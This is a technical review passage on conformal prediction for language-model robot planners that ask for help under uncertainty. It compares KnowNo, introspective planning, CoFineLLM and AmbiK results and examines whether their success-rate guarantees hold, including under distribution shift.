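For their main test, Liang and colleagues added hazards to KnowNo's kitchen tasks. The scenes now included an oven, a deep fryer, a grill, electronic devices, clothing, and trays, pans and plates of various materials. Some requests have only one safe reading, such as "Place the tray in the oven" when one tray is metal and the other plastic. Others have several safe readings, and some are unsafe however the robot reads them. The calibration set had 400 scenarios and the test set had 200. The methods that use conformal prediction had a target success rate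 of 85 percent. The figures below are percentages, and GPT-4 Turbo was the planner.

| Method | Success | Help | Over-ask | Overstep | Exact set | Unsafe contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 | 7.0 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 | 3.0 |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 | 0.5 |
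| Retrieval-Q-CoT, direct | 88.0 | 65.0 | 2.6 | 26.1 | 81.5 | 4.5 |
| Prompt Set with reasoning, direct | 87.5 | 67.0 | 10.3 | 30.8 | 79.0 | 5.0 |

With conformal prediction, introspective planning cut over-asking from 51.3 to 6.4 percent. These percentages fit 78 clear scenarios, so needless questions fell from 40 to 5. Total questions fell by less, from 155 to 126, so the whole reduction came from clear instructions. Success rose from 84.5 to 87.5 percent, a difference of six scenarios that may be due to chance.

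Introspective planning lowered the overstep rate, but the number of unjustified actions barely changed. It acted alone more often than KnowNo, in 74 scenarios rather than 45, so both overstep rates correspond to roughly 16 scenarios. A user could still trust the robot more when it acted alone.

The weaker GPT-3.5 improved even more. In the same safety test, its over-ask rate fell from 88.5 to 9 percent and its help rate from 94 to 71.5 percent. On the ordinary kitchen tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's over-ask rate fell from 47.6 to 3.2 percent and its help rate from 72 to 60.5 percent. The success rate was 83 percent with both methods.

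KnowNo is a somewhat weak baseline because its planner answers without reasoning and sees only a few fixed examples. Retrieval-Q-CoT with the same calibration is a fairer comparison, since it also reasons and retrieves examples but does not see the marked answers. In GPT-3.5 tests in the early version of *Introspective Planning*, Retrieval-Q-CoT had only a slightly higher exact set rate than KnowNo, and only at targets below 85 percent. The marked answers therefore seem to matter, at least with a weaker model.

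Lin and colleagues describe the method as separating uncertainty caused by ambiguity from uncertainty caused by difficulty. Liang and colleagues, however, warn that it cannot distinguish between types of uncertainty, and that relying on it where safety is critical could therefore lead to unsafe behaviour. The planner's explanation often includes whether a request is vague, but the threshold is applied only to the scores, so a 0.3 caused by vague wording has the same effect as a 0.3 caused by not knowing what melts in an oven.

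### Better results without the guarantee

The "direct" version of introspective planning uses the same stored examples and reasoning, but the model then lists the options it considers valid. The robot acts if the list has one option and asks if it has several. This version did better than the calibrated one on every measure in the table except the help rate, which was 4.5 percentage points higher. With GPT-4 Turbo, the simpler Retrieval-Q-CoT also matched or beat calibrated introspective planning on success, over-asking and exact sets.

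Direct prediction asked for help in 135 of the 200 scenarios and never over-asked, although only 122 scenarios were not clear. The extra 13 were probably requests with no safe reading, for which the list contained only "an option not listed here" and the robot needed a new instruction.

The calibrated robot succeeds less often than the direct method partly because its target is only 85 percent. A higher target would raise its success rate but add more wrong options to its sets, so it would not produce exact sets like the direct method's.

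The multiple-choice question is probably a larger part of the problem. The planner may have written that options A and C are both valid, but it has to answer with a single letter. If it gives A a score of 0.95 and C a score of 0.04, C scores no better than a wrong option in some other scene, so a single threshold can't include C and exclude the wrong option. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their conformal method treats the options as mutually exclusive. Direct prediction avoids this by reading the planner's conclusion from the list.

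Reasoning can also make the letter scores too extreme. Once the planner has written that C is the right action, it is likely to give C almost all the probability, even if another attempt would have led to a different answer. The scores then mostly measure how well the letter fits the explanation, rather than whether the explanation is right. Averaging the scores over several attempts might help, but it would require more queries.

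Direct prediction also works with commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities, because it needs only the model's text output. It avoids the separate scoring query.

Conformal prediction is useful because the user can choose the success rate, and that rate depends much less on the quality of the planner. In the safety test, Auto-CoT succeeded 85.5 percent of the time with GPT-4 Turbo but only 44 percent with GPT-3.5. Prompt Set with reasoning fell from 87.5 to 69.5 percent. Calibrated introspective planning fell only from 87.5 to 85 percent, and the weaker model asked more questions to make up for its mistakes. Direct introspective planning fell from 96.5 to 91 percent, but a developer could not have known in advance that the drop would be so small.

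Direct prediction can still offer some guarantee. It was right in 193 of 200 test scenarios. If those scenarios are independent draws from the ones the robot will meet, and nobody used them to adjust the prompt, a standard calculation gives 99 percent confidence that its true success rate is at least about 92 percent. KnowNo needs much the same assumptions for a fixed calibration set, and the labelling takes similar work. Liu and colleagues reason similarly when they run whole tasks and count the failures.

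Such a test certifies only the success rate the method already has. On this evidence, a user who needs 85 or 90 percent could accept direct prediction. But direct prediction has no setting to change if the user needs 99 percent, whereas a calibrated robot can reach that rate by asking more often. It would be sensible to test direct prediction on labelled scenarios first, and to calibrate on a separate set if it falls short.

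### Predicting every valid option

KnowNo guarantees that the set contains the action the person wanted. When a request is vague, identifying all the valid options may be more useful, because they determine whether the robot has anything to ask. Liang and colleagues tried to identify them with conformal prediction.

The method scores whole groups of options. Five options, A to E, form 31 non-empty groups, such as {A}, {A, C} and {B, D, E}. The model scores each group on whether it contains all the valid options and no others. Calibration then sets a threshold that the correct group passes at the target rate. The robot acts alone only if exactly one group passes and that group has a single option.

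The early version of *Introspective Planning* presented this as a seamless extension. The later version reports that the sets were very conservative and worked less well than the ordinary ones. When all three methods tested used this weaker approach, introspective planning still over-asked less than the other two at targets from 70 to 95 percent and overstepped less at all targets.

The robot's strict rule for acting alone explains much of this. If A is the only valid option but the groups {A} and {A, B} both pass the threshold, the robot has to ask, even though it has found the right answer. Any group that adds a plausible extra option to the correct one can cause a question this way. The guarantee also requires the robot to find every valid option, although the person wants only one.

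Yuan and colleagues pursue the same aim with an ordinary prediction set. If a calibration step has several correct options, they use the one with the lowest confidence:

nonconformity score = 1 − min over steps, min over correct options of p(y | x)

KnowNo uses the highest score among the acceptable options, while Yuan and colleagues use the lowest. For a person who would accept either cookie tray, KnowNo would record 0.58 for the metal tray, and Yuan and colleagues would record 0.32 for the glass one. With a threshold based on the lowest scores, the prediction set includes all the correct options at the target rate, so the robot asks instead of guessing what the person left unsaid. But lower scores also lower the threshold, so wrong options can pass it more easily. Yuan and colleagues report that their sets stayed small compared with those of earlier methods for vision-language models, and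 that their method improved on uncalibrated robots by 30 percent in ambiguous scenarios.

### Were the examples and the calibration set the same tasks?

The guarantee requires the method to treat calibration scenarios like new ones, which it would not do if the stored examples were also the calibration set. Liang and colleagues describe a "calibration or training dataset" of 400 kitchen scenarios, and in the early version the store was the same size as the calibration set. It is unclear whether they used one group of 400 tasks for both purposes or two separate groups of 400.

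If the same tasks were used for calibration and as stored examples, the search for similar examples would retrieve each calibration task itself. The prompt would then contain that task with its correct answer and a reason for it, so the planner would give the correct action a very high score. New tasks have no such copy in the store. The threshold would be based on scores that were too high, so it would exclude the correct action too often on new tasks. Their scores would no longer be exchangeable with the calibration scores.

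If the model had been shown the answer to every calibration task, success should have fallen far below the target, but the results suggest this didn't happen. Calibrated introspective planning succeeded between 83 and 87.5 percent of the time in the two kitchen tests with each of the two models, while KnowNo, which has no store of examples, succeeded between 83 and 84.5 percent. But a test with 200 scenarios could easily miss a shortfall of two or three points.

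The software could skip a task's own entry when searching the stored examples, which would remove most of the problem. Using separate tasks for storage and calibration would remove it entirely. Since 200 stored examples were enough, a developer with 400 labelled tasks could store half and calibrate with the other half, though the smaller calibration set would make the robot ask for help somewhat more often.

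### CoFineLLM: training for smaller sets

Introspective planning leaves the model unchanged, whereas Wang and colleagues fine-tune it so that fewer wrong options reach the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p_y, where p_y is the model's confidence in the correct action. This raises p_y but does not account for the threshold. The cross-entropy is almost the same whether a wrong action scores just above the threshold or just below it, although only a score above it triggers a question.

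CoFineLLM adds a second term to the loss (the quantity that training reduces):

L = L_CE + λ × L_CP

L_CP = average of ψ × max(0, p_max − δ)

Here δ is the conformal threshold, p_max is the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The factor ψ is 1 if the correct action reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose δ is 0.2, the correct action scores 0.6 and the strongest wrong action scores 0.3. The penalty is 0.1, and training lowers the wrong action's score. If the wrong action scored 0.15, the robot would not ask, so there would be no penalty. There would also be no penalty if the correct action scored only 0.1, because the model must first learn the right answer, which the cross-entropy term trains it to do.

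The penalty applies only to the highest-scoring wrong action, because once that action is below the threshold, all the other wrong actions are too. The training objective therefore targets the number of questions, not just the average set size.

The threshold changes during training, so the software recalculates it from a calibration set every ten *epochs* (passes through the training data). Wang and colleagues describe a smooth version of the factor ψ that is easier to train with, but their settings list the strict version, which is either 0 or 1. The strict version seems better because, with the smooth one, the model could also reduce the penalty by lowering its confidence in the correct action, and the cross-entropy term would have to counteract that.

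### Why the earlier loss failed to train

Stutz and colleagues had already published a loss of this kind, ConfTr, for image classifiers in 2022. It gives each option k a soft degree of membership in the prediction set:

C_k = σ((p_k − δ) / β)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply. ConfTr rewards the model for including the right answer and penalises it for large sets. The version that Wang and colleagues tested has no cross-entropy term.

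The starting model was Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google. Before fine-tuning, it gave high confidence to a wrong action in every validation question. When confidence is close to 0 or 1, small changes to the model barely affect C_k, so the loss is almost flat and its gradient is too small to guide training. The ConfTr model never stopped asking for help at every step, because every prediction set contained all six available actions.

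Cross-entropy avoids this by using the logarithm of the probability, which magnifies changes in very small numbers. Language models compute probabilities from raw scores called *logits*. If the correct action has probability 0.001, a small increase in its logit raises that probability by only about a thousandth of the increase, but it reduces the cross-entropy loss, −log p, by almost the full amount. Cross-entropy therefore corrects the model most strongly when it is confidently wrong.

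ConfTr may still suit planners despite this comparison. A developer could fine-tune the model with cross-entropy first and then switch to ConfTr, or add a cross-entropy term to ConfTr's loss, and either version would have been a stronger baseline. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) also combines a classification loss with a penalty on sets above a chosen size, so this pairing isn't limited to planners.

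### What the extra term added

Wang and colleagues tested the method in BabyAI-Text, a simulated grid world in which an agent moves between keys, balls, boxes and doors. A typical mission is "put the yellow ball next to the red key". The agent has six actions, such as turning left or picking something up, so the planner doesn't have to write its own options. They used 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for evaluation, and averaged the results over three runs.

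At a target of 95 percent, the original model asked at every step. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy alone cut the help rate to 12.7 percent of steps, and the extra term cut it further to 9.7 percent. Coverage was the same with both. The share of missions completed without any help rose from 41.2 to 49.8 percent.

Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounts for most of the improvement over the original model. The remaining improvement is about what a developer would gain by keeping the ordinary model and lowering the target by two or three percentage points. It is still worthwhile, since it takes little extra work once a developer is fine-tuning anyway.

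Wang and colleagues trained the model for a 95 percent target, then tested it at others:

| Target | Help rate, cross-entropy only | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions without help, cross-entropy only | Missions without help, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

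The benefit is large at lower targets but almost disappears at 96 percent, only one point above the training target. This is probably because the loss stops lowering a wrong action's score once it falls below the threshold used in training. A stricter target lowers the threshold, so wrong actions that ended up just below the old threshold reach the new one and enter the prediction set. They stay out of the set at lower targets, which raise the threshold. If this explanation is right, developers should train for the strictest target they expect to use.

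The penalty worked best at the lowest nonzero weight tested. The help rate was 11.5 percent with λ at 0.5, 10.1 percent at 0.3 and 9.7 percent at 0.1. A smaller weight might do better, although at zero the rate is 12.7 percent.

Wang and colleagues describe only three sets of missions, and fine-tuning uses two of them, including the calibration set. They note that a developer could use a different set for the final threshold, but they don't describe one. If they reused the same 400 missions, the guarantee would not strictly apply. The effect is probably much smaller than with stored examples, because the calibration answers influence the model only through the threshold used in fine-tuning. A simulator can also easily produce another 400 missions, so there is little reason to reuse the original ones.

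The grid world does not test ambiguous requests. Its missions name their objects clearly, so nearly every question comes from the planner's ignorance and is worth removing. Household requests can be ambiguous, and the penalty could then remove questions the robot should ask. Suppose 80 percent of people who say "the drawer" mean the top one and 20 percent mean the middle one. Cross-entropy alone would teach the model to give the drawers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The penalty would lower the middle drawer's probability in four examples for every one in which it lowered the top drawer's, so the middle drawer could drop out of the prediction set. Calibration would still protect the average success rate, but the failures would fall on the people who wanted the middle drawer.

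### Newer models and other ways to decide

The published results for introspective planning cover models only up to GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models do not reliably ask more often. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a helper tells a model which piece to place, and the model can either place a piece or ask a question. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7 percent of turns with images and 23.8 percent of turns with text. The newer GPT-5.5 asked in 6.2 and 8.8 percent, respectively, and GPT-4.1 in 3.5 and 1.6 percent. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too few questions for the study to determine whether they asked at the right moments.

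With images, all three models asked more often when their stated beliefs were spread over more possibilities, but the connection was too weak to show which turns needed a question. A robot calibrated on such a weak signal would probably have to ask often.

*SG-CoT* (2026) also uses direct prediction. The planner reasons over a *scene graph*, a structured list of the objects in a scene and how they relate, and decides when to ask without a conformal threshold. The tests used 400 trials, a quarter of them with clear instructions. On the measure of ambiguity detection, earlier methods averaged 77 percent when the ambiguity was in the instruction, but only 56.6 percent when it was in the scene, such as two red blocks that both match the request. Introspective planning may share this weakness, since it chooses its examples by the instruction alone. SG-CoT did better than the earlier methods with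 both models tested, and better with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B.

Some recent studies compare methods at the same number of questions, which avoids having to judge a robot that succeeds more but also asks more. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) does this, with KnowNo and introspective planning among its baselines. Zhang and colleagues do the same for robots that have to find an object in an image, and their two conformal methods beat KnowNo at every number of questions allowed. One method scores all the candidate objects together and improves quickly after a few questions, but it considers only the five most likely objects, so further questions eventually stop helping. The other scores each object separately and gains less from the first few questions, but it has no such limit.

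## Checking whether the promised success rate is met

Fewer questions are only an improvement if the robot still succeeds as often as the user specified. The proof that it will assumes that the software works correctly and that the home resembles the calibration scenarios. A developer can check both assumptions by keeping the threshold fixed, running the planner on new labelled scenarios, and counting how often the prediction set contains the correct action.

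### What one test can show

If the true success rate is p, the rate measured in n independent test tasks has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true success rate of 85 percent, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points with 200 tasks and about 5 with 50. Measured rates usually fall within two standard errors of the true rate, which here means between 80 and 90 percent with 200 tasks and between 75 and 95 percent with 50. In Ren and colleagues' food-sorting trial, plans succeeded in 76 percent of 50 tasks, against a target of 75 percent. That result would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 65 or 85 percent.

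Small shortfalls are hard to detect. A robot with a true success rate of 85 percent completes 161 or fewer of 200 tasks about one time in twenty, so a developer might reject a promise of 85 percent if the robot completes 161 or fewer. But a robot with a true rate of 82 percent would score that low only about a third of the time. To catch this three-percentage-point shortfall four times out of five, the developer needs about 900 tasks.

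Coverage also depends on which scenarios are in the calibration set. With 400 calibration scenarios, it varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. Including the noise from 200 test tasks raises the standard deviation of measured coverage to about 3.1 points. More test tasks reduce the test noise but not the variation between calibration sets. A long test therefore shows whether one robot's threshold is good, but gives little evidence of how the method would do with another calibration set.

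### Repeated random splits

A developer with 600 labelled scenarios can shuffle them, calibrate on 400, test on the other 200, and repeat this many times. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) averaged their results over three random splits in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. Mean coverage was 90.2 percent, against a target of 90 percent, across eight small language models answering hard multiple-choice questions.

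With 400 calibration scenarios, a target of 85 percent and no ties, the average success rate over many splits should be 341/401, or 85.0 percent. Results from individual splits should have a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points. A different average points to a software fault, such as taking the score at the wrong rank.

However, shuffling makes the calibration and test scenarios exchangeable, wherever they came from. If all 600 came from a laboratory kitchen, the average will still be 85 percent, even if the robot fails constantly in real homes. Random splits therefore test the calculation but not the assumption that the calibration scenarios are exchangeable with those the robot will meet in use. To test that assumption, the developer has to collect the test scenarios separately, where people will use the robot.

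### Target and achieved rates

The table compares the targets with the measured rates. For KnowNo these are rates of plan success.

| System and test | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, food sorting, 50 tasks | 75% | 76% |
| KnowNo, office kitchen, PaLM 2 | 85% | 87% |
| KnowNo, office kitchen scenarios, GPT-3.5 | 85% | 87% |
| KnowNo, two arms | 85% | 84% |
| KnowNo, rerun by Liang and colleagues, four tests of 200 tasks | 85% | 83.0–84.5% |
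| Introspective planning, the same four tests | 85% | 83.0–87.5% |
| KnowNo, rerun by Ivanova and colleagues | 80% | 79% |
| S-ATLAS, teams of robots | 90% | 94.6% |
| HERACLEs, missions in a formal language | 90% | 93.3% |
| CoFineLLM, 400 missions, three runs | 85% | 97.0% |
| CoFineLLM, same missions | 90% | 97.6% |
| CoFineLLM, same missions | 95% | 98.7% |
| CoFineLLM, same missions | 96% | 99.0% |

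None of these published results is more than two percentage points below its target, which is reassuring. But developers who found a large shortfall would probably have looked for a mistake before publishing.

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang and colleagues report using KnowNo's setting, δ = 0.01, for the fixed-set correction, which should raise average coverage to about 89 percent. Oddly, their eight results, for two methods, two models and two kinds of kitchen task, are close to 85 percent, with an average of 84.4 percent.

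A more likely explanation than bad luck is that the software used the ordinary rank, without the correction. One test of 200 tasks could fall that far below 89 percent by chance, but the ordinary and safety tasks had separate test sets, and the chance of both doing so is roughly one in a hundred. This explanation is an inference from the success rates, not from the code. If it is right, the results support only the average guarantee, and a developer who copied the procedure would have nearly an even chance of getting a threshold that doesn't meet the promised success rate.

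KnowNo's own trials can't show whether its software applied the correction. With the correction, the expected success rate would be about 89 percent in the kitchen, where the measured rates were 86 and 87 percent, and about 80 percent in food sorting, where the measured rate was 76 percent. Chance could explain all of these differences.

### Why CoFineLLM beat its target by so much

In CoFineLLM, by contrast, Wang and colleagues measured coverage of 97 percent, well above the target of 85 percent. With 400 calibration missions, coverage should exceed the target by at most a quarter of a point on average. Random variation in calibration and testing has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain a 12-point gap.

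The robot consistently failed only about a fifth to a quarter as often as the target allowed. It failed in 3 percent of missions when the target allowed 15 percent, in 2.4 percent when it allowed 10, in 1.3 percent when it allowed 5, and in 1 percent when it allowed 4.

Ties could cause an excess, but that is unlikely here because about 12 percent of the calibration missions would need exactly the same score as the threshold. At the 85 percent target, some prediction sets contained two actions, so the threshold was at most 0.5, where such ties should be rare. They are more likely near 1, because fine-tuned models give many answers a confidence close to 1 and software that keeps only a few digits may round these to the same number.

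The way Wang and colleagues count success is a better explanation. They count the missions in which the planner produced a correct plan, with help where needed. The theoretical limit applies only to how often the prediction sets contain every action of the plan recorded as correct. A grid world usually offers several routes to the same object, and turning left twice leaves the robot facing the same way as turning right twice, so a robot can leave the recorded plan and still complete the mission.

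The set sizes fit this explanation. At the 85 percent target, the average set had 1.010 actions and the robot asked at 1.0 percent of steps, so almost no set was empty. If the sets missed the recorded plan in 15 percent of missions, the robot usually took another action without asking, and it still succeeded in about 12 of every 15 such missions. S-ATLAS and HERACLEs, which come from the same research group, also exceed their targets, perhaps for the same reason. Reporting coverage of the recorded plan separately from mission success would show whether this explanation is correct.

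Exceeding the requested success rate is little burden to the user, because the robot rarely asks for help. But the number the user enters no longer corresponds to the robot's actual success rate. Requesting 95 percent instead of 85 percent changes that rate by less than two percentage points.

### A broken guarantee or a useless set

A robot can meet its target success rate without being useful. Before fine-tuning, the small model in CoFineLLM succeeded in 100 percent of missions, but only by asking for help at every step.

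The opposite fault is a robot that seldom asks for help but is right less often than promised, because its small prediction sets leave out the correct action too often. To tell the two faults apart, a developer has to measure both coverage and the help rate. Low coverage means the guarantee has failed, either because of a mistake or because the scenarios have changed. If coverage is high but the robot asks constantly, the guarantee holds and the scores are poor.

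This distinction matters for AmbiK, the largest published comparison of conformal methods on ambiguous household instructions.

### AmbiK

Ivanova and colleagues built AmbiK from 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. The two tasks in a pair share a scene and differ by a few words. In one pair, the first task asks the robot to fill "the glass food storage container" with honey, and the second asks it to fill just "the food storage container", although the scene also contains a plastic one. The scenes have about 23 objects on average, compared with three in KnowNo's, and the plans average more than seven actions. Language models wrote the tasks, and three people checked them.

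The ambiguous tasks fall into three types, according to what the robot should do:

- **Preferences** (42 percent): only the person knows the answer, as with the honey, so the robot should ask.
- **Common sense** (42.5 percent): most people would know the answer, such as using the toaster to toast bread, so the robot should act.
- **Safety** (15.5 percent): knowledge of hazards gives the answer, such as choosing a microwave-safe plate, so the robot should also act.

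Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP with four models and a target of 80 percent. They used 100 tasks for calibration and 800 for testing. Each task has a few keywords that the correct action should contain, such as "glass", and the score is the share of these keywords found in the prediction set. Each cell below gives the percentages for clear, preference, common-sense and safety tasks, in that order.

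| Method | Model | Help rate | Keywords found |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 6 / 16 / 12 |
| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 7 / 6 |
| KnowNo | Llama-2-7B | 58 / 56 / 54 / 56 | 32 / 32 / 32 / 26 |
| KnowNo | Llama-3-8B | 52 / 50 / 52 / 52 | 36 / 17 / 16 / 18 |
| LAP | GPT-3.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 1 / 0 |
| LAP | GPT-4 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 7 / 7 |
| LAP | Llama-2-7B | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
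| LAP | Llama-3-8B | 8 / 8 / 9 / 8 | 29 / 13 / 17 / 22 |
| LofreeCP | GPT-3.5 | 34 / 24 / 40 / 26 | 18 / 15 / 16 / 13 |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22 / 18 / 27 / 19 | 14 / 12 / 11 / 9 |
| LofreeCP | Llama-2-7B | 100 / 99 / 100 / 100 | 53 / 47 / 46 / 53 |
| LofreeCP | Llama-3-8B | 75 / 77 / 77 / 81 | 44 / 29 / 25 / 30 |

Under every method, the robot asked for help about as often on clear tasks as on preference tasks. With LofreeCP and GPT-3.5, it even asked less often when it should have (24 percent) than when the instruction was clear (34 percent).

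Ivanova and colleagues conclude that token probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. They argue that the GPT models assign almost all their confidence to one option, so the prediction set usually contains only that option. They also point out that LofreeCP and the Binary method, neither of which uses token probabilities, found more keywords in most tests.

The results don't fully support this conclusion. Calibration should compensate for overconfidence by lowering the threshold, as it did when Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, so bad scores should make a robot ask too often. But the GPT robots in AmbiK never asked and still missed most of the keywords. Their sets should have contained roughly 80 percent of the keywords if they had contained the correct action in 80 percent of tasks, so the guarantee appears to have failed.

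The published calibration values also suggest a mistake. For KnowNo they are 1.00 with both GPT models and 0.17 with Llama-3-8B. If these values are q̂, the thresholds (1 − q̂) are about 0 and 0.83. A threshold near 0 admits almost every option, so the GPT robots should have asked for help nearly every time. Two options can't both pass a threshold of 0.83, so the Llama robot should never have asked. But the reported help rates are 0 percent for GPT and about 50 percent for Llama. These rates would make sense if the software had used 1.00 and 0.17 as the thresholds, but those thresholds would not give the target success rate. The scores may also be on an unusual scale, since the values for LAP go up to 3.35 and one minus a probability can't exceed 1.

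Other figures in the paper also conflict. LAP with GPT-3.5 found 2 percent of the keywords on clear tasks in one table and 41 percent in another. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 reportedly gave the ambiguous task a larger set than the clear task in 27 percent of pairs, counting only pairs in which the clear task's set was not empty. Those larger sets must have contained at least two options, yet the help rate was zero.

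AmbiK provides evidence that these planners could not distinguish clear instructions from vague ones, at least with the prompts used. LofreeCP and Binary have the same weakness, so it isn't specific to methods that use token probabilities.

The labels are also open to dispute. Derner reused AmbiK's preference pairs in 2026 but left out those about choosing between interchangeable pieces of tableware, reasoning that a sensible assistant would just pick one. One of AmbiK's examples is a choice between a glass mug and a ceramic one. In a blind check, Derner agreed with the intended label for 34 of 40 clear tasks and 36 of 40 ambiguous ones.

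### Tests in unfamiliar scenes

The guarantee does not cover distribution shift, but success may still stay close to the target. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 tasks with new objects and instructions, keeping the target at 85 percent. It succeeded in 80.0 percent of tasks with GPT-3.5 and 85.0 percent with GPT-4 Turbo. A robot with a true success rate of 85 percent would score 80 percent or lower on 100 tasks about one time in eight, so the GPT-3.5 result is only weak evidence that the shift lowered success below the target.

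KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 95.0 percent of tasks in the test of clear instructions and 93.5 percent in the test of ambiguous ones, compared with 83.0 percent on the ordinary mixture. Combining the tasks from the two tests in any proportion would give a success rate between 93.5 and 95.0 percent, so these tasks must have been easier for the planner than the ordinary ones. Distribution shift can therefore also raise success above the target, and the robot then asks for help more often than it needs to.

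For introspective planning, Liang and colleagues report results on these three sets only for the direct version. It succeeded in 88 percent of the unfamiliar tasks with GPT-3.5 and 92 percent with GPT-4 Turbo. The calibrated version might be more vulnerable than KnowNo. If a new request resembles nothing in the store, the retrieved examples help less than they did during calibration, and the correct action's score may fall below the threshold set then.

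Wang and colleagues calibrated CoFineLLM in the grid world of keys and balls, then tested it in a smaller one with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The target success rate was 95 percent, and 98.1 percent of 80 missions succeeded, compared with 95.1 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. They interpret these results as evidence of robustness to the change in environment.

The new world was probably easier, though. It had 15 cells instead of 36, so the routes were presumably shorter. The share of missions that CoFineLLM completed without help rose from 49.8 to 71.7 percent. New object names may have hurt the planner while shorter missions helped it. A test with new objects in a 36-cell grid would separate the two effects.

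### How much coverage a shift can cost

A simple bound limits the damage. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Let P be the distribution of the calibration scenarios and Q that of the new ones. "The correct action reaches the threshold" is one such event. Its probability can therefore fall by at most d when the robot moves from P to Q:

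coverage under Q ≥ 1 − ε − d(P, Q)

Suppose a tenth of the requests in a new home involve an appliance absent from calibration, and the rest are as before. The distance between the old and new distributions of requests is then at most 0.10, so a target success rate of 85 percent guarantees at least 75 percent. The bound is slightly pessimistic here, because even if the robot failed on every request involving the new appliance, its average success rate would be 0.9 × 85, or 76.5 percent.

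The bound is hard to use because nobody knows the distance. If every scene in the new home contains something that never appeared in calibration, the distance is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. The developer could instead compare the scores of correct actions in calibration and in the new home, since these may be similar even when the scenes aren't. But that requires labelled scenarios from the new home, which the developer could use to recalibrate instead.

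*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with the help of conformal prediction, uses question answering to test the bound. It trains and calibrates Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a target coverage of 88 percent. Coverage stayed above the bound on every other test set, including GPQA-Diamond, which has much harder science questions. This is a weak test of usefulness because coverage can be above the bound but far below the target.

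### Correcting for a shift

If the developer can put a limit on the distance, they can compensate for the shift in advance by adding that limit to the target success rate. To allow for a distance of 0.05 and still reach 85 percent, the developer calibrates for 90 percent. With 400 scenarios, the threshold then comes from the 361st score instead of the 341st.

*Robust* conformal prediction seeks valid coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the original, according to *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning in changed environments. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) achieves this by raising the calibrated cut-off, which enlarges the prediction sets. With larger sets, a household robot asks more questions every day, including days when nothing has changed. The developer also has to guess what distance to use.

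Reweighting requires more knowledge but wastes less. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019 to give each calibration case a weight:

w(x) = (probability of x in the new setting) / (probability of x in calibration)

If drawer requests made up 20 percent of the calibration scenarios but make up 40 percent of the requests in a new home, the software counts each drawer scenario twice and each of the others 0.75 times when it calculates the threshold. This weighting makes the threshold less precise, since 400 scenarios weighted this way carry about as much information as 320 unweighted ones.

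Reweighting works only if the same request still has the same meaning. It can't help if the old owner kept drinks in the top drawer and the new one keeps them in the middle drawer, because the same requests now have different right answers. It also can't handle an appliance that never appeared in calibration, because there are no calibration scenarios with that appliance to give more weight to.

The developer may not know how the mixture has changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate what kind of case each new one is, and adjusts the threshold to match. On a language task, both this method and the standard one roughly met the target on average, but the standard one's results varied more between trials. The new method's guarantee depends on the quality of the classifier, and the method can include more answers than necessary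 when the shift is mild.

Online recalibration makes no assumption about what has changed. Gibbs and Candès proposed a version in 2021 that adjusts the error rate after every case:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct action and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target success rate of 85 percent and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.85 percentage points, which makes the robot more cautious, and a success raises it by 0.15 points. The adjustments balance when the set misses 15 percent of the time, so the long-run success rate approaches the target even if the household keeps changing, but the method doesn't guarantee the rate in any particular week.

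A household robot has difficulty getting feedback on actions it takes without asking. The answer to a question shows whether the correct action was in the robot's set, but if the robot acts alone and puts the Coke in the wrong drawer, it learns of the mistake only if the person complains. If the software counts silence as success, it will record too few misses and let the robot ask less and less. Occasionally asking even when the set contains only one action would give a more accurate estimate of how often the set misses the correct action, though some of those questions would be unnecessary.

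None of the planners described so far uses reweighting or online recalibration. Researchers have mostly kept the old threshold and counted successes in the new setting, which measures any drop in the success rate but doesn't correct it.

### When the model's settings change

The guarantee can also fail if the household stays the same but the planner changes. A developer may compress the planner to fit a robot's onboard computer, or change its *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme. Either change alters the scores, but the threshold is still based on the old ones.

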